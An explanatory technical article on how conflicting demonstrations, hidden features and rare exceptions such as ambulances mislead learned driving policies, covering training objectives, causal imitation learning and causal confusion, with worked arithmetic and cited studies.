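# Conflicting training examples and rare exceptions: how they mislead a learned policy, and how to estimate the chance of a mistake

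## The ambulance example and the basic terms

Conflicting training examples pair the same situation, or nearly the same one, with different actions or verdicts. They turn up whenever engineers train a machine to act, whether it copies people or practises in a simulator. Many of these conflicts are harmless, because competent drivers often do the same thing in different ways. Others involve an exception, a case that calls for a different action from most similar cases, and a machine that misses the exception can do harm.

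Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), a group at MIT and Microsoft Research, explain the problem with an ambulance. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* describes a car that learns to drive, turn and stop in a simulator with no emergency vehicles. When the car later meets an ambulance on a real road, it will "confidently keep driving rather than pull over". MIT News (2019), in *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"*, adds that the car lacks the sensors to tell an ambulance from a large white car. The car has cruised beside large cars many times while a person monitored it and found nothing wrong. When one large white vehicle turns out to be an ambulance, the car keeps driving, and the person marks the action as unacceptable. The feedback now contains many approvals and one objection for what the car's sensors register as the same situation.

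This raises the questions of what training does with such examples and how a system that has received mixed verdicts on a situation can estimate its chance of making a mistake there. Better training does not always remove the need for that estimate. In the journal version of the work, *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) warn against simply retraining the car on the objection. If the car cannot tell the two vehicles apart, it will apply what it learns beside the ambulance when it is beside the white car, where it should keep driving at the speed limit. So they leave the car's behaviour as it is and train a separate model to predict where that behaviour may be wrong, so the car can ask a person for help there.

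The ambulance was only an illustration, and the group ran its experiments on simple video games, but driverless cars do have trouble with real ambulances. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, wrote to the industry about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes and blocked the paths of ambulances and firefighters. According to Carrier Management (2026), an insurance trade publication, the letter also listed failures to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke and traffic cones. Engadget, in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, mentions a Waymo car in Austin that blocked an ambulance on its way to a shooting. These incidents are weak evidence about conflicting examples, since a car can get in the way for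 other reasons. Engadget also describes Waymo cars that got stuck in San Francisco after a power cut took out the traffic lights.

### States, policies and two ways of learning

The *true state* of the world is everything about a moment that could affect which action is right, such as the vehicle in the next lane being an ambulance, its siren being on, and a patient being inside. The *observation* is the part that reaches the learner, such as camera images and the car's own speed. Ramakrishnan and colleagues treat the observation as a fixed function of the true state. Because the function leaves facts out, several true states can produce the same observation, which researchers call perceptual aliasing. The person in the ambulance example was consistent and gave different verdicts on different true states. The verdicts appear contradictory only because the car records both under the same observation.

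A *policy* is the learned rule that maps an observation *o* to an action *a*, usually written *a* = π(*o*). For a car, the action may be a choice such as "drive on" or "pull over", or a set of numbers for the pedals and steering wheel. The action depends only on the observation, so the policy must respond the same way to the ambulance and the white car, which produce the same observation. An observation is a *blind spot* if the policy's response to it is unacceptable in at least one real situation that produces it.

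A *reward* is a number that scores an action taken in a given state. The designer of a driving simulator might give points for progress along the route and subtract many points for a collision. If the simulator has no ambulances, the reward never penalises failing to yield to one.

In *reinforcement learning*, the policy tries out actions and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that bring more reward over time. Engineers like to do this in a simulator, where crashes do no harm. But in the ambulance example's simulator, driving on past a large white vehicle is always correct, so further practice only strengthens the habit. Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that no amount of simulated experience can teach the car to act well on a distinction missing from its observations. The simulated training contains no conflicting examples; these arise later, when a person gives feedback on the road.

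*Behaviour cloning* trains a policy without a reward. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, contrasts reinforcement learning, in which a human expert scores the learner's behaviour, with imitation learning, in which the expert performs the task. Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. The recorded performance is a *demonstration*, a sequence of observations paired with the expert's actions. Behaviour cloning uses ordinary supervised learning to train the policy to predict the action from the observation. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) traces the method in driving back to ALVINN, an early neural network that turned raw camera images into steering commands.

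*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) uses an open-source city driving simulator to train a policy to imitate an expert driver. Each action consists of a throttle value and a brake value between 0 and 1 and a steering value between −1 and 1, recorded twenty times a second. Each observation covers the last quarter of a second of camera images, laser scans, vehicle telemetry and lane positions. Training minimises the average gap between the policy's three numbers and the expert's. A policy with a small gap on the recordings can still drive badly, because one mistake can carry the car into situations that no demonstration covers. If the policy errs at a rate ε on the expert's own recordings and a drive lasts *T* steps, its total penalty for bad driving can exceed the expert's by an amount that grows as fast as *T*²ε.

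With behaviour cloning, the training data can already contain the conflict. If a hundred human drivers carried on beside a large white vehicle and one pulled over, the learner has to fit all of them.

### Four reasons for one odd record

Suppose an engineer finds 101 nearly identical observations in a log, 100 paired with "drive on" and one with "pull over". The engineer can't tell from the log why that one action differs, and the right fix depends on the reason.

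The driver may have reacted to a *hidden feature*, a fact that decides the right action but is missing from the observation. Perhaps the driver heard a siren and the car has no microphone. Simulated experts can also react to hidden features, because they are often programs with access to the simulator's internal data. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) studied one such expert in the CARLA simulator, whose braking could depend on pedestrians and vehicles outside the learner's view. They rewrote the expert to ignore what the learner's sensors could not pick up and to drive more cautiously where perception is unreliable, for instance at night. They then trained the same model on a dataset of the same size. Its driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions, rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on a benchmark with routes of about two kilometres, but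 only from 83.6 to 84.9 on one with routes of about 150 metres. The rewrite changed several things at once, so the whole gain cannot be attributed to removing hidden features. However, the new expert drove no better than the old one, and the model improved because the learner could follow the new demonstrations.

Alternatively, the cue was in the observation but was rare. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SIREN-Bench* that datasets recorded on real roads contain only the encounters with emergency vehicles that happened to occur. The cue can also be narrower than "there is an ambulance". In their simulator, surrounding traffic follows the normal rules while the siren is off, even if the emergency vehicle runs a red light. When the siren is on, nearby cars change lanes to clear a path or, at the highest level of urgency, move to the edge of their lanes and stay there until the vehicle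 has passed. A learner that responded only to an ambulance's shape and paint would still have the wrong rule.

A hidden feature and a rare cue can produce the same visible failure. Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, studied a CARLA scenario in which an emergency vehicle approaches fast from behind. Earlier models failed to yield, which Holtz and colleagues attributed to missing all-round camera coverage in one model and too little training data in another. Their own model, BevAD, has six cameras covering every direction. It also failed when they trained it on a smaller dataset, but it learned to merge out of the way once they added more driving scenarios. Adding such data would have helped little if the car had no rear view.

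The third possibility is that the driver made a mistake. A driver may mistake a white delivery van for an ambulance and pull over. The opposite error is harder to spot. A distracted driver fails to yield to an ambulance, and the log gains one more "drive on". *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019), a companion paper to the ambulance work, assumes that people have blind spots of their own and perform tasks inconsistently. An engineer who knew that the odd record was an error could safely delete it, but deleting a real exception would remove the only evidence that it exists.

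A system's planned action can also differ from a person's without either being wrong. On a wide road, for example, a driver can safely move over to give a large vehicle more room or stay in lane. Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this kind of disagreement an action mismatch, and they caution that a system that counts every mismatch as an error will label many safe situations as dangerous.

### What "corrupted" can mean

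Conflicting examples can corrupt a policy by preventing it from ever learning the exception. In the log of 101 records, a policy that always drives on agrees with the drivers 100 times, or 99% of the time. It would also score about 99% on a test set with the same proportions, even though it would fail beside every ambulance.

The policy can also learn a compromise that suits neither case. Many behaviour-cloning systems train on squared error, and the single number that minimises squared error over a set of examples is their average. If "drive on" is a brake value of 0 and "pull over" is a brake value of 1, the average here is 1/101, or about 0.01, which is too little braking to help an ambulance. An even split is worse, because if half the drivers steer left around an obstacle and half steer right by the same amount, the average goes straight into it.

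Holtz and colleagues describe this effect in driving, where a planner that outputs one trajectory tends to interpolate between several valid ones. They compared this single-trajectory planner with a diffusion planner, which learns a distribution over trajectories and draws one from it. When both planners produced ordinary timed trajectories, the rate of failures from inappropriate acceleration was 0.505 for the single-trajectory planner and 0.391 for the diffusion planner. But the advantage depended on scale, and the single-trajectory planner did slightly better in their experiments with little training data.

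In the remaining sense of the word, the policy learns the exceptional behaviour and then shows it in ordinary cases. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a driving model on scenes in which a pedestrian steps out from behind a vehicle that blocks the view. They paired each scene with a control that had the same vehicle in the same place but no pedestrian. When they left the controls out of training, the share of test cases without a predicted collision rose from 0.751 to 0.944, but the model had mostly learned to hold back whether or not a pedestrian was there. In the scenes without a pedestrian, the measure of forward progress fell from 0.669 to 0.224, and the rate of unnecessary braking rose from 0.003 to 0.050. The rate of extra braking in response to the pedestrian fell from 0.165 to 0.035.

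Stopping when uncertain is often not the safer choice on a public road, especially near an emergency. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) explains that driverless cars already have a standard fallback for uncertain situations, which is to slow down, pull over, stop and switch on the hazard lights. Experience on real roads suggests that cars stopped this way can obstruct traffic, delay emergency crews and create extra work for them.

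## Situations that look alike to the learner but need different actions

The function *f* turns the true state *s* into the observation *o*. In the ambulance example, *f* is many-to-one because *f*(ambulance) and *f*(white car) are the same. The log contains only *o*, so the fact that explains the person's verdict is lost before training begins.

More recordings of the same kind do not bring it back. Demonstrations show the learner how often experts take action *a* after observation *o*, and that frequency is a blend:

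P(*a* | *o*) = Σ P(*s* | *o*) × P(*a* | *s*), summed over all the true states *s* that produce *o*.

Here P(*s* | *o*) is the share of those moments in which the true state was *s*, and P(*a* | *s*) is how often the experts take action *a* in that state. If 1% of the large white vehicles are ambulances and the experts always act correctly, "pull over" appears in 1% of the records. With 1,000 records, a learner will typically misjudge that share by about 0.3 percentage points, and with a million, by about 0.01. More records improve its estimate of how often drivers pull over but don't help it tell when they do. A larger neural network doesn't help either, because it still gives the same output for the same input.

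The argument holds only if the two states produce exactly the same observation. Two camera images are never quite identical, and they may contain a small clue to the difference between the states, such as a strip of reflective paint. More data can then help if the learner comes to use that clue.

### Missing sensors and ignored features

The ambulance example has two versions that need different fixes. In the version that MIT News describes, the car lacks the necessary sensors. In their 2019 companion paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume that the car can perceive plenty of features but has learned to ignore many of them. The simulator used for training contained cars and trucks but no ambulances. The distance to the next vehicle affected the reward there, so the policy learned to depend on it. Neither a light bar on a roof nor the colour of the trees affected the reward, so training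 gave the policy no reason to respond to them.

Both cars drive past the ambulance, so watching them doesn't reveal the cause. If a car's input includes the light bar but the policy ignores it, demonstrations in which the light bar matters can teach the policy to use it. If the car's sensors can't register the difference, those demonstrations only add more conflicting examples. To investigate, an engineer can train a separate classifier on the raw recordings to tell ambulances from other white vehicles. If it succeeds on recordings not used in training, the recordings contain the information needed to tell them apart. If it fails, the sensors may be inadequate, or the classifier may have had too few ambulances to learn from.

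Making a policy attend to every feature is a poor fix for the ones it ignores. Real trees, for example, differ in colour from simulated ones, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that a system that treats every such difference as important will mark harmless places as dangerous. Their method for deciding who should have control uses human demonstrations to pick out the features that matter.

The missing fact can also be about the task rather than the road. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the simulated expert in CARLA follows a detailed route, while the learner usually gets a single target point. The same camera images can therefore precede a lane change in one recording but not in another. The researchers gave the learner three points (the previous, current and next targets) and reduced the distance at which the next target replaces the current one. The driving score rose from 87.3 to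 89.3 on the short routes and from 40.7 to 42.1 on the long routes, though the long-route gain is within the variation between training runs.

### One thousand examples under each training objective

Suppose the merged observation appears 1,000 times in the training data. In 990 cases the driver continued, logged as moving 0 metres sideways, and in the other 10 the driver pulled over by 3 metres. Suppose every driver was right, so there were 990 white cars and 10 ambulances. What the policy learns depends on the training objective.

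With squared error, the policy outputs one distance *x*, and its average loss is

*L*(*x*) = 0.99*x*² + 0.01(*x* − 3)².

Setting the slope to zero gives *x* = 0.03. The car swerves 3 centimetres beside every large white vehicle, which doesn't help an ambulance and isn't what any driver did. The loss there is 0.0891, compared with 0.0900 for never moving, so the ten ambulances have little effect on training.

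Squared error also penalises a needless 3-metre swerve and a failure to yield to an ambulance equally, since each is 3 metres off. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection using the example of an emergency stop. A planned path that runs ahead of the human driver's may end in a collision, while one that lags behind by the same distance tends to be safe, yet both have the same squared error. *DriveDPO* adds to the training target a simulator's safety score that combines collisions, staying on the drivable area, progress, time to collision and comfort. The score does not measure whether the car yields to an ambulance, so it would not fix that case.

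Cross-entropy is the usual objective when the policy chooses among named actions. The policy assigns a probability *q* to "pull over", and training minimises

−0.99 log(1 − *q*) − 0.01 log *q*.

The minimum is at *q* = 0.01, the observed frequency. If the car draws its action at random from these probabilities, it pulls over in 1% of its decisions, whether it is beside a white car or an ambulance. Beside white cars, the chance of at least one unnecessary pull-over in 100 independent decisions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A car that decides twenty times a second makes 100 decisions in five seconds. Real systems usually commit to each action for longer than a twentieth of a second, which reduces the number of independent draws.

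Many systems avoid the randomness by always taking the most likely action. Such a policy agrees with the drivers in 99% of cases but never pulls over for an ambulance. The policy that draws at random agrees with them in 98.02% of cases (0.99² + 0.01²), so a developer who compared the two on accuracy would prefer the one that never pulls over.

A policy trained to maximise reward also takes into account how bad each mistake is. Let *B* be the penalty for blocking an ambulance and *N* the penalty for a needless stop. The average penalty is 0.01*B* for continuing and 0.99*N* for pulling over, so the policy yields only if *B* is more than 99 times *N*. If it yields, it pulls over beside all 1,000 vehicles, and 990 of those stops are needless. The threshold rises as ambulances become rarer. If one large white vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance, *B* must be more than 999 times *N* before the policy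 will yield.

### Policies that can hold several actions at once

Robotics researchers have worked hard to avoid policies that average several possible actions into a useless one. A mixture policy outputs several candidate actions with a probability for each. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a plausible action remains. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that can pass an obstacle on either side. A diffusion policy can represent both routes.

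After training on the 1,000 examples, an ideal policy of this kind would put 99% of its probability at 0 metres, 1% at 3 metres and almost none at 3 centimetres. It no longer averages the two actions, so when the car pulls over, it moves the full 3 metres. But like the cross-entropy policy, it still pulls over in a random 1% of cases, because the observation doesn't distinguish the cases that require it. A random choice works for the drone because both ways round the obstacle are safe at that moment, but beside a large white vehicle only one of the two actions is right, and the random choice doesn't depend on which one it is.

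In practice, a diffusion policy may not even preserve the rare action. *Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) tested one on Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place and can go round either side. The ordinary policy took the less common side in only 2.40% of runs, and changing how training assigns noise raised this to 35.00%. In two other tasks, each with four demonstrated ways of acting, the ordinary policy lost some of them completely. The modified policy kept all four, but the success rate fell from 100.00% to 93.33% in one task and from 86.67% to 73.33% in the other. An action that makes up only 1% of the data is presumably at high risk of disappearing too. Restoring it would make the policy pull over at random again, not specifically for ambulances.

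It is also unclear how much harm averaging does in practice. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary regression policies with flow policies, close relatives of diffusion policies, on 28 robot benchmarks. When both used the same network design, regression did about as well on most tasks and fell behind only on some that demand high precision. At moments when several actions were possible, the flow policy's outputs formed a single cluster. In Push-T, every planned path went to the same side. Replacing each random draw with the mean of 64 draws should fail badly if the draws contain incompatible actions, but success fell only from 0.97 to 0.95 on Push-T and from 0.80 to 0.76 on Tool-Hang, a precise insertion task.

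*Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It attributes most of the gap to how squared error treats prediction errors during training, although its proposed alternative cannot represent several separate actions either. So the 3-centimetre swerve follows from the arithmetic, but these benchmarks offer little evidence that such averaging is the usual reason regression policies fail. The benchmarks mostly contain alternative ways of doing a task, and the results might differ for a rare exception with a hidden cause.

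*MARS Policy* (2026) proposes keeping several actions available only at ambiguous decision points and behaving like a regression policy elsewhere, which makes learning more efficient. The car beside a large white vehicle is at an ambiguous point, so it would keep both actions available but still have to choose between them without knowing which is right.

### Retraining on the complaint

If an engineer retrains the car on a person's objection, the car also applies the new behaviour to the white cars. In the example, this helps 10 ambulances but causes 990 needless stops, some perhaps in fast traffic. The person will object to those stops too, and training on the new objections returns the policy to where it started.

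An engineer might partially retrain the policy by counting each of the ten pull-overs several times. This is a common remedy for rare cases that the learner can recognise, but here it cannot tell them from the other cases. Ramakrishnan told MIT News that the system notes that it did something wrong, "but it doesn't know why". With squared error, counting the pull-overs ten times moves the car 0.28 metres sideways, and counting them 99 times moves it 1.5 metres, perhaps far enough to straddle two lanes. A policy that takes the most likely action does not change until the count passes 99, and then it changes beside all 1,000 vehicles.

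Retraining can sometimes remove the blind spot even though the car still cannot tell the merged states apart, because more than one action can be acceptable in a given state. In their experiments, Ramakrishnan and colleagues counted an action as acceptable if its long-run value came within a set margin of the best action's. If a third action is acceptable in all the merged states, retraining the policy to take it removes the blind spot. On a wide road, for example, slowing a little and leaving room on one side might be acceptable beside both kinds of vehicle.

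The expert that Nguyen and colleagues rewrote relies on compromises like this. It slows down at night, brakes for nearby hazards without waiting for an exact forecast of a collision, and treats other vehicles as larger than they are when it turns across oncoming traffic. A learner can copy all of this without the precise speeds available in the simulator. On a narrow road with an ambulance behind, though, there may be no such compromise. The car then needs more information or a person's help, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues warn that its own uncertainty estimates can be misleading there.

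### When a learner can match an expert who sees more

Causal imitation learning is the study of when a learner can do well without the expert's sensors. Its central notion is the unobserved confounder, a fact that affects both the expert's action and the outcome but is missing from the recorded data. A hidden feature that determines the right action is one example.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) uses the example of learning to drive from drone recordings of highway traffic. The drone records the positions and speeds of the cars but not the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver sees and reacts to. In a simplified numerical version, every quantity is 0 or 1. The right acceleration depends on the tail light and the positions together, and the driver scores 1 every time. In the drone's data, the driver's acceleration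 is 0 or 1 equally often, whatever the positions are. A learner that reproduces those frequencies perfectly therefore picks its acceleration at random and scores 0.5 on average.

They then give a test for when imitation can succeed, which they call the π-backdoor criterion. It uses a causal diagram, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effects. The engineer erases the arrows that leave the action *X*, so that any remaining path between *X* and the outcome *Y* runs through something that influenced the expert's choice. The engineer then looks for a set *Z* of variables that the learner can observe before it acts and that blocks all these paths, meaning that once *Z* is known, the paths carry no further information between *X* and *Y*. In symbols, *Y* must be independent of *X* given *Z* in the diagram without *X*'s outgoing arrows. If such a set exists, the learner can match the expert's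 performance by copying how often the expert takes each action for each value of *Z*:

π(*x* | *z*) = P(*x* | *z*).

If no such set exists, no policy derived from the demonstrations and the diagram can guarantee a match. In the highway example, the path from acceleration back to the tail light and on to the outcome stays open because the tail light is not in the data. If the tail light influenced the driver but not the outcome, the path would disappear and copying would work. Demonstrations that conflict because of a hidden fact can therefore still be safe to imitate if that fact does not affect the outcome. The criterion holds automatically if the learner observes everything the expert used, as ordinary behaviour cloning assumes.

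A learner that lacks one of the expert's sensors can sometimes still match the expert. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) describes a driver who looks ahead and hears car horns from behind and from the side. The learner has no microphone, but its cameras cover the front, rear and sides, and in this example the positions of the surrounding cars determine whether a horn sounds. The learner can therefore work out from the images what the driver heard and match the driver's perfect score of 1. Without the side cameras it cannot, and no policy based on the front and rear views averages more than 0.5. Similarly, a car that cannot hear a siren might still respond correctly if its rear camera shows flashing lights or if it detects the traffic behind it moving aside.

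Driving consists of many decisions in a row, which makes the test harder to apply. Kumor and colleagues construct a case with two actions in which the expert's second action depends only on a signal that the learner can see, so the learner can copy it exactly. But the second action produces a good outcome only when combined with the expert's first action, which depended on a hidden fact, so the learner again averages 0.5. Their version of the test therefore works backwards from the last action and checks each one assuming the learner takes all the later ones. It also allows the learner to get an early action wrong if its later actions cancel the effect on the outcome. For example, a car that picks the wrong lane may have time to change before the junction.

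The strictness of the criterion limits how useful these results are. It requires the learner to match the expert in every world that fits the diagram, including worlds constructed to make the learner fail. The numerical examples are such worlds, and hiding one variable in them reduces the learner to guessing. The ambulance example also fails the criterion, but a policy that never yields still acts correctly 99% of the time. How bad the remaining 1% is matters more, but the criterion does not measure it. Zhang and colleagues also show that the frequencies in the data sometimes permit imitation when the diagram alone does not. Both approaches require someone to draw the diagram, and an engineer who has never thought of ambulances will leave them out.

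### Recovering the hidden feature from history

One camera frame may not reveal an ambulance, but ten seconds of video might, because it could show the vehicle approaching fast and other drivers moving over. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, describes using past observations to work out hidden conditions as a basic requirement for robots. It adds that a robot can also act to gain information, for instance by pushing an object slightly to see how it responds.

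However, giving the policy its recent history can backfire. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies learners that keep repeating their own last action, which the paper calls latching. It cites earlier driving systems that did this with steering, braking and acceleration.

A game with five levers shows how a learner can mistake its own actions for an expert's. One lever is correct for the whole episode, and only the expert knows which. After each pull, the learner gets a signal, sometimes false, of whether the lever was correct. Suppose the expert pulls the correct lever 90% of the time and the signal is right 70% of the time. The learner first pulls a lever at random, which has a 20% chance of being correct, and gets a negative signal. By Bayes' rule, the chance should fall to about 10%. But a learner trained only on recordings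 of the expert has seen only pulls made by the expert, which were usually correct. It treats its own random pull as an expert's choice and estimates the chance at 79%. So it pulls the same lever again, treats the second pull as further evidence that the lever is correct, and soon ignores the negative signals altogether.

A self-driving car could make the same mistake beside an ambulance. Drivers in the demonstrations pull over for ambulances, so if one has kept driving for the last few seconds beside a large white vehicle, that vehicle is almost certainly not an ambulance. A cloned policy that receives its own recent actions as input may therefore treat not having pulled over as evidence that there is no ambulance.

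Interactive training can prevent this. In a method called DAgger, the learner acts, and the expert says what it would have done in the resulting situations. The learner then trains on histories that contain its own mistakes and stops treating its past actions as an expert's. The offline learner estimates the hidden context by multiplying the probabilities that the expert would take each past action by the probabilities of the resulting observations. The correct estimate leaves out the action probabilities. In the lever game, Swamy and colleagues found that the interactive learner matched the expert whenever the signal carried any information. The offline learner matched the expert in some settings and failed in others, and a small change in the error rates could determine which happened. Where it failed, it was right about one time in five even after 2,000 pulls.

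Further experiments used simulated running robots. In one task, the expert knew the target speed, but the learner knew only whether it was above or below it. Giving the learner the last five steps of history made behaviour cloning perform worse. DAgger's performance did not drop sharply with history, and with enough time in the episode, it predicted the expert's actions better than it did without history. In a second task, the robot learned its target speed only at step 200, and history again hurt behaviour cloning and helped DAgger predict the expert's actions. The tasks are simple, with four training runs each, but the results fit the theory.

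The guarantee holds only if the hidden context stays fixed for the episode and the history eventually reveals it. The learner must also be able to recover from its early mistakes, and the episode must be long enough that those mistakes matter little on average. The theory also assumes an expert who can answer questions during training, or an environment where the learner can practise. An ambulance fits these conditions poorly because it arrives mid-drive and is gone within a minute or so, and a car that blocks it for the first twenty seconds has already done the harm. History is more likely to help with facts that last, such as a slippery road.

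### Hidden facts and hidden noise

Some facts are hidden from the expert too. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates what only the expert can see from noise that neither the expert nor the learner can see. In its example, airline staff set prices using knowledge of seasons and local events that are missing from the data. The recorded prices also reflect changes in operating costs that the staff did not know about when they set the profit margin. A learner should try to infer the seasons but should not imitate the price changes caused by operating costs. In driving, a siren may be heard by the driver but missing from the data, while a gust of wind is noise hidden from both driver and learner. If the wind pushes the car sideways, the log may record the movement as if the driver had intended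 it.

Their model for the recorded action at time *t* is

*a*ₜ = π_E(*s*ₜ, *u*ₜ) + *e*ₜ,

where π_E is the expert's policy, *s*ₜ is the observed state, *u*ₜ is what only the expert sees and *e*ₜ is the noise. Behaviour cloning on histories picks up part of *e*ₜ, because a gust that began a moment ago has left its mark on the recent past. Shao and colleagues assume that the noise is independent of the noise *k* steps earlier. The history up to that earlier time still helps to predict the present situation but carries no information about the present gust. So they look for a policy whose errors average to zero for every such older history, a technique that economists know as instrumental-variable regression. It works on fixed recordings, without an expert to question. It outperformed earlier causal methods in simulated control tasks, including one modelled on ticket pricing.

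In exchange, it needs stronger assumptions. The noise must simply add to the action, and the engineer must know *k* or an upper limit for it. A larger *k* also weakens the method, because older history predicts the present less well. Even when the method works, the learner recovers only the expert's average action given the history. If the history leaves a 1% chance that the white vehicle is an ambulance, that average is again 3 centimetres to the side. If the history raises the chance to 99%, the average is 2.97 metres, and the car pulls over.

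### Adding the missing sensor later

A manufacturer might equip its new cars with an ambulance detector and train them on old recordings that do not show which vehicles were ambulances. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021) analyse this situation in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* and find that it can go badly wrong. The old log contains 99% "continue" and 1% "pull over". The drivers could have been yielding to ambulances that made up 1% of vehicles, or yielding to ordinary cars and blocking ambulances that made up 99%. The data fit both explanations equally well. Common sense rules out the second, but it may not help in less familiar tasks.

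If the engineer knows that ambulances were as common in the log as they are on the road, at 1%, only the first reading remains possible, assuming the policy responds to each kind of vehicle in a fixed way. If the known frequency were 50%, both readings would remain possible. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that when the frequency is unknown and the hidden context does not affect how the situation develops, the recordings can fit both an optimal policy and the worst possible one. The recordings are more informative if the context does affect what happens next, for instance because an ambulance speeds away once it has room.

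The result changes if the learner can practise with the new sensor and receives a reward score for what it does. The paper's algorithm then reweights the old recordings to allow for the unknown frequencies and converges on an optimal policy. The algorithm requires every context the learner will meet to appear in the recordings. For the car, it also needs a score that penalises blocking an ambulance, which the simulator in the original example never supplied.

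## Rare exceptions that the learner can see

Now suppose the car has a microphone and cameras on every side, so its input contains the siren and the flashing lights. The ambulance and the white car now produce different observations, so the policy can yield to the ambulance without also stopping beside the white car. With enough examples, any of the training objectives in the last section would lead to the right rule. But ambulances are rare, so the policy has few examples to learn from.

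### A small share of the loss

In a driving log, one frame in 10,000 might show an ambulance that the car should yield to. If the policy gives "pull over" a probability of 1% in those frames, its cross-entropy loss there is −log 0.01, or about 4.6. If an ordinary frame has a loss of 0.05, the ambulance frames add 0.00046 to the average loss, which is less than 1% of it. Learning to yield would lower the average about as much as a 1% improvement on ordinary driving, and an engineer watching the training curve would probably not notice either change.

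With unlimited training, the policy could make both improvements. But real training stops after a limited number of steps, each using a small batch of frames. If a batch holds 256 frames drawn at random, about 2.5% of batches contain an ambulance frame, and the rest only adjust the policy's ordinary driving.

Counting frames also overstates how many distinct examples the log contains, because consecutive frames are nearly identical. At ten frames a second, a 20-second encounter with an ambulance fills 200 frames. If one frame in 10,000 shows an ambulance, the log has one encounter per two million frames, or about 56 hours of driving. A thousand hours would contain about 18 encounters.

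This problem already affects much more common events. Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) found in *RedLight-VLA* that hard braking took up about 1.5% of the frames in a real driving log, and starting from rest about 2.8%. They describe some policies that brake late or too gently, and others that stop well but then fail to set off again. Neither fault shows up clearly in the average distance between the planned path and the driver's. In the example above, ambulance frames are 150 times rarer than hard-braking frames.

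### Cues that accompany the right action

A policy that yields in every recorded encounter may still have learned to respond to the wrong thing, a mistake researchers call causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. If the training images include the dashboard, a policy can predict braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in front of the car. On the road, the light comes on only after the policy has braked, so a policy that relies on the light doesn't start braking. If the engineer masks the dashboard, the same network learns to respond to the pedestrian.

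De Haan and colleagues tested for it by adding the expert's previous action to the input in simulated control tasks and Atari games. In the games, the action appeared as a small number on the screen. Policies with this extra information needed many more demonstrations to do as well as policies without it, or never did as well. In Pong, it reduced the error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the score in play.

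The paper also reports an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game. A policy that received the car's past path predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without it (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove only about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. Testing on recordings did not reveal the fault because the misleading cue still worked there.

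As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one policy with random parts of the input masked, so that it can act on any subset of the input variables. They then find the right subset by asking an expert about the situations where versions of the policy that use different subsets disagree most, or by running these versions and comparing their rewards. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ subsets, and the method assumes that the image has already been divided into meaningful variables.

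Later methods tend to use knowledge of which cue is likely to mislead. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) targets the previous action and trains without interacting with the environment. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to steer the policy towards the relevant parts of the image. Changing the data can also help. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) describes training sets in which the camera angle revealed an object's position. Robots relied on the angle less when each part of the data was more varied and the parts were more alike. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) instead changes the internal prediction that the robot acts on, and reports that performance drops less when the camera, lighting or background changes.

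This problem is especially likely with rare exceptions, because a few examples share many features by chance. Suppose a scene has 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features, each present half the time. If the recordings contain five ambulance encounters, about 31 of these features will be present in all five. A policy that yields to flashing lights only when one of those features is present, such as daylight, fits the recordings perfectly. With 20 encounters, the expected number of such features falls to about 0.001.

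Other drivers mislead the policy more systematically. In many recorded encounters, nearby cars have already started to move aside, so the policy may learn to follow them. This fails when the policy's own car is first in the queue and everyone behind is waiting for it to move.

Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, describe a similar risk in current driving models. If the cars ahead brake mostly at intersections, a planner may learn to slow down at intersections, even empty ones, and react sluggishly to a braking car elsewhere. Their remedy approximates a standard formula from causal inference:

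P(*Y* | do(*S* = *s*)) = Σ P(*Y* | *S* = *s*, *Z* = *z*) × P(*Z* = *z*), summed over the contexts *z*.

Here *S* is what the planner sees, *Y* is its plan and *Z* is the context, such as being at an intersection. The formula weights the plan in each context by how common that context is overall, not by how often it accompanies *s*. The contexts are unlabeled, so Tang and colleagues use clusters of a trained model's internal features. The formula also needs examples of *s* in every context. If all five ambulances appeared on wide roads, there is no data for estimating the plan when an ambulance appears on a narrow one.

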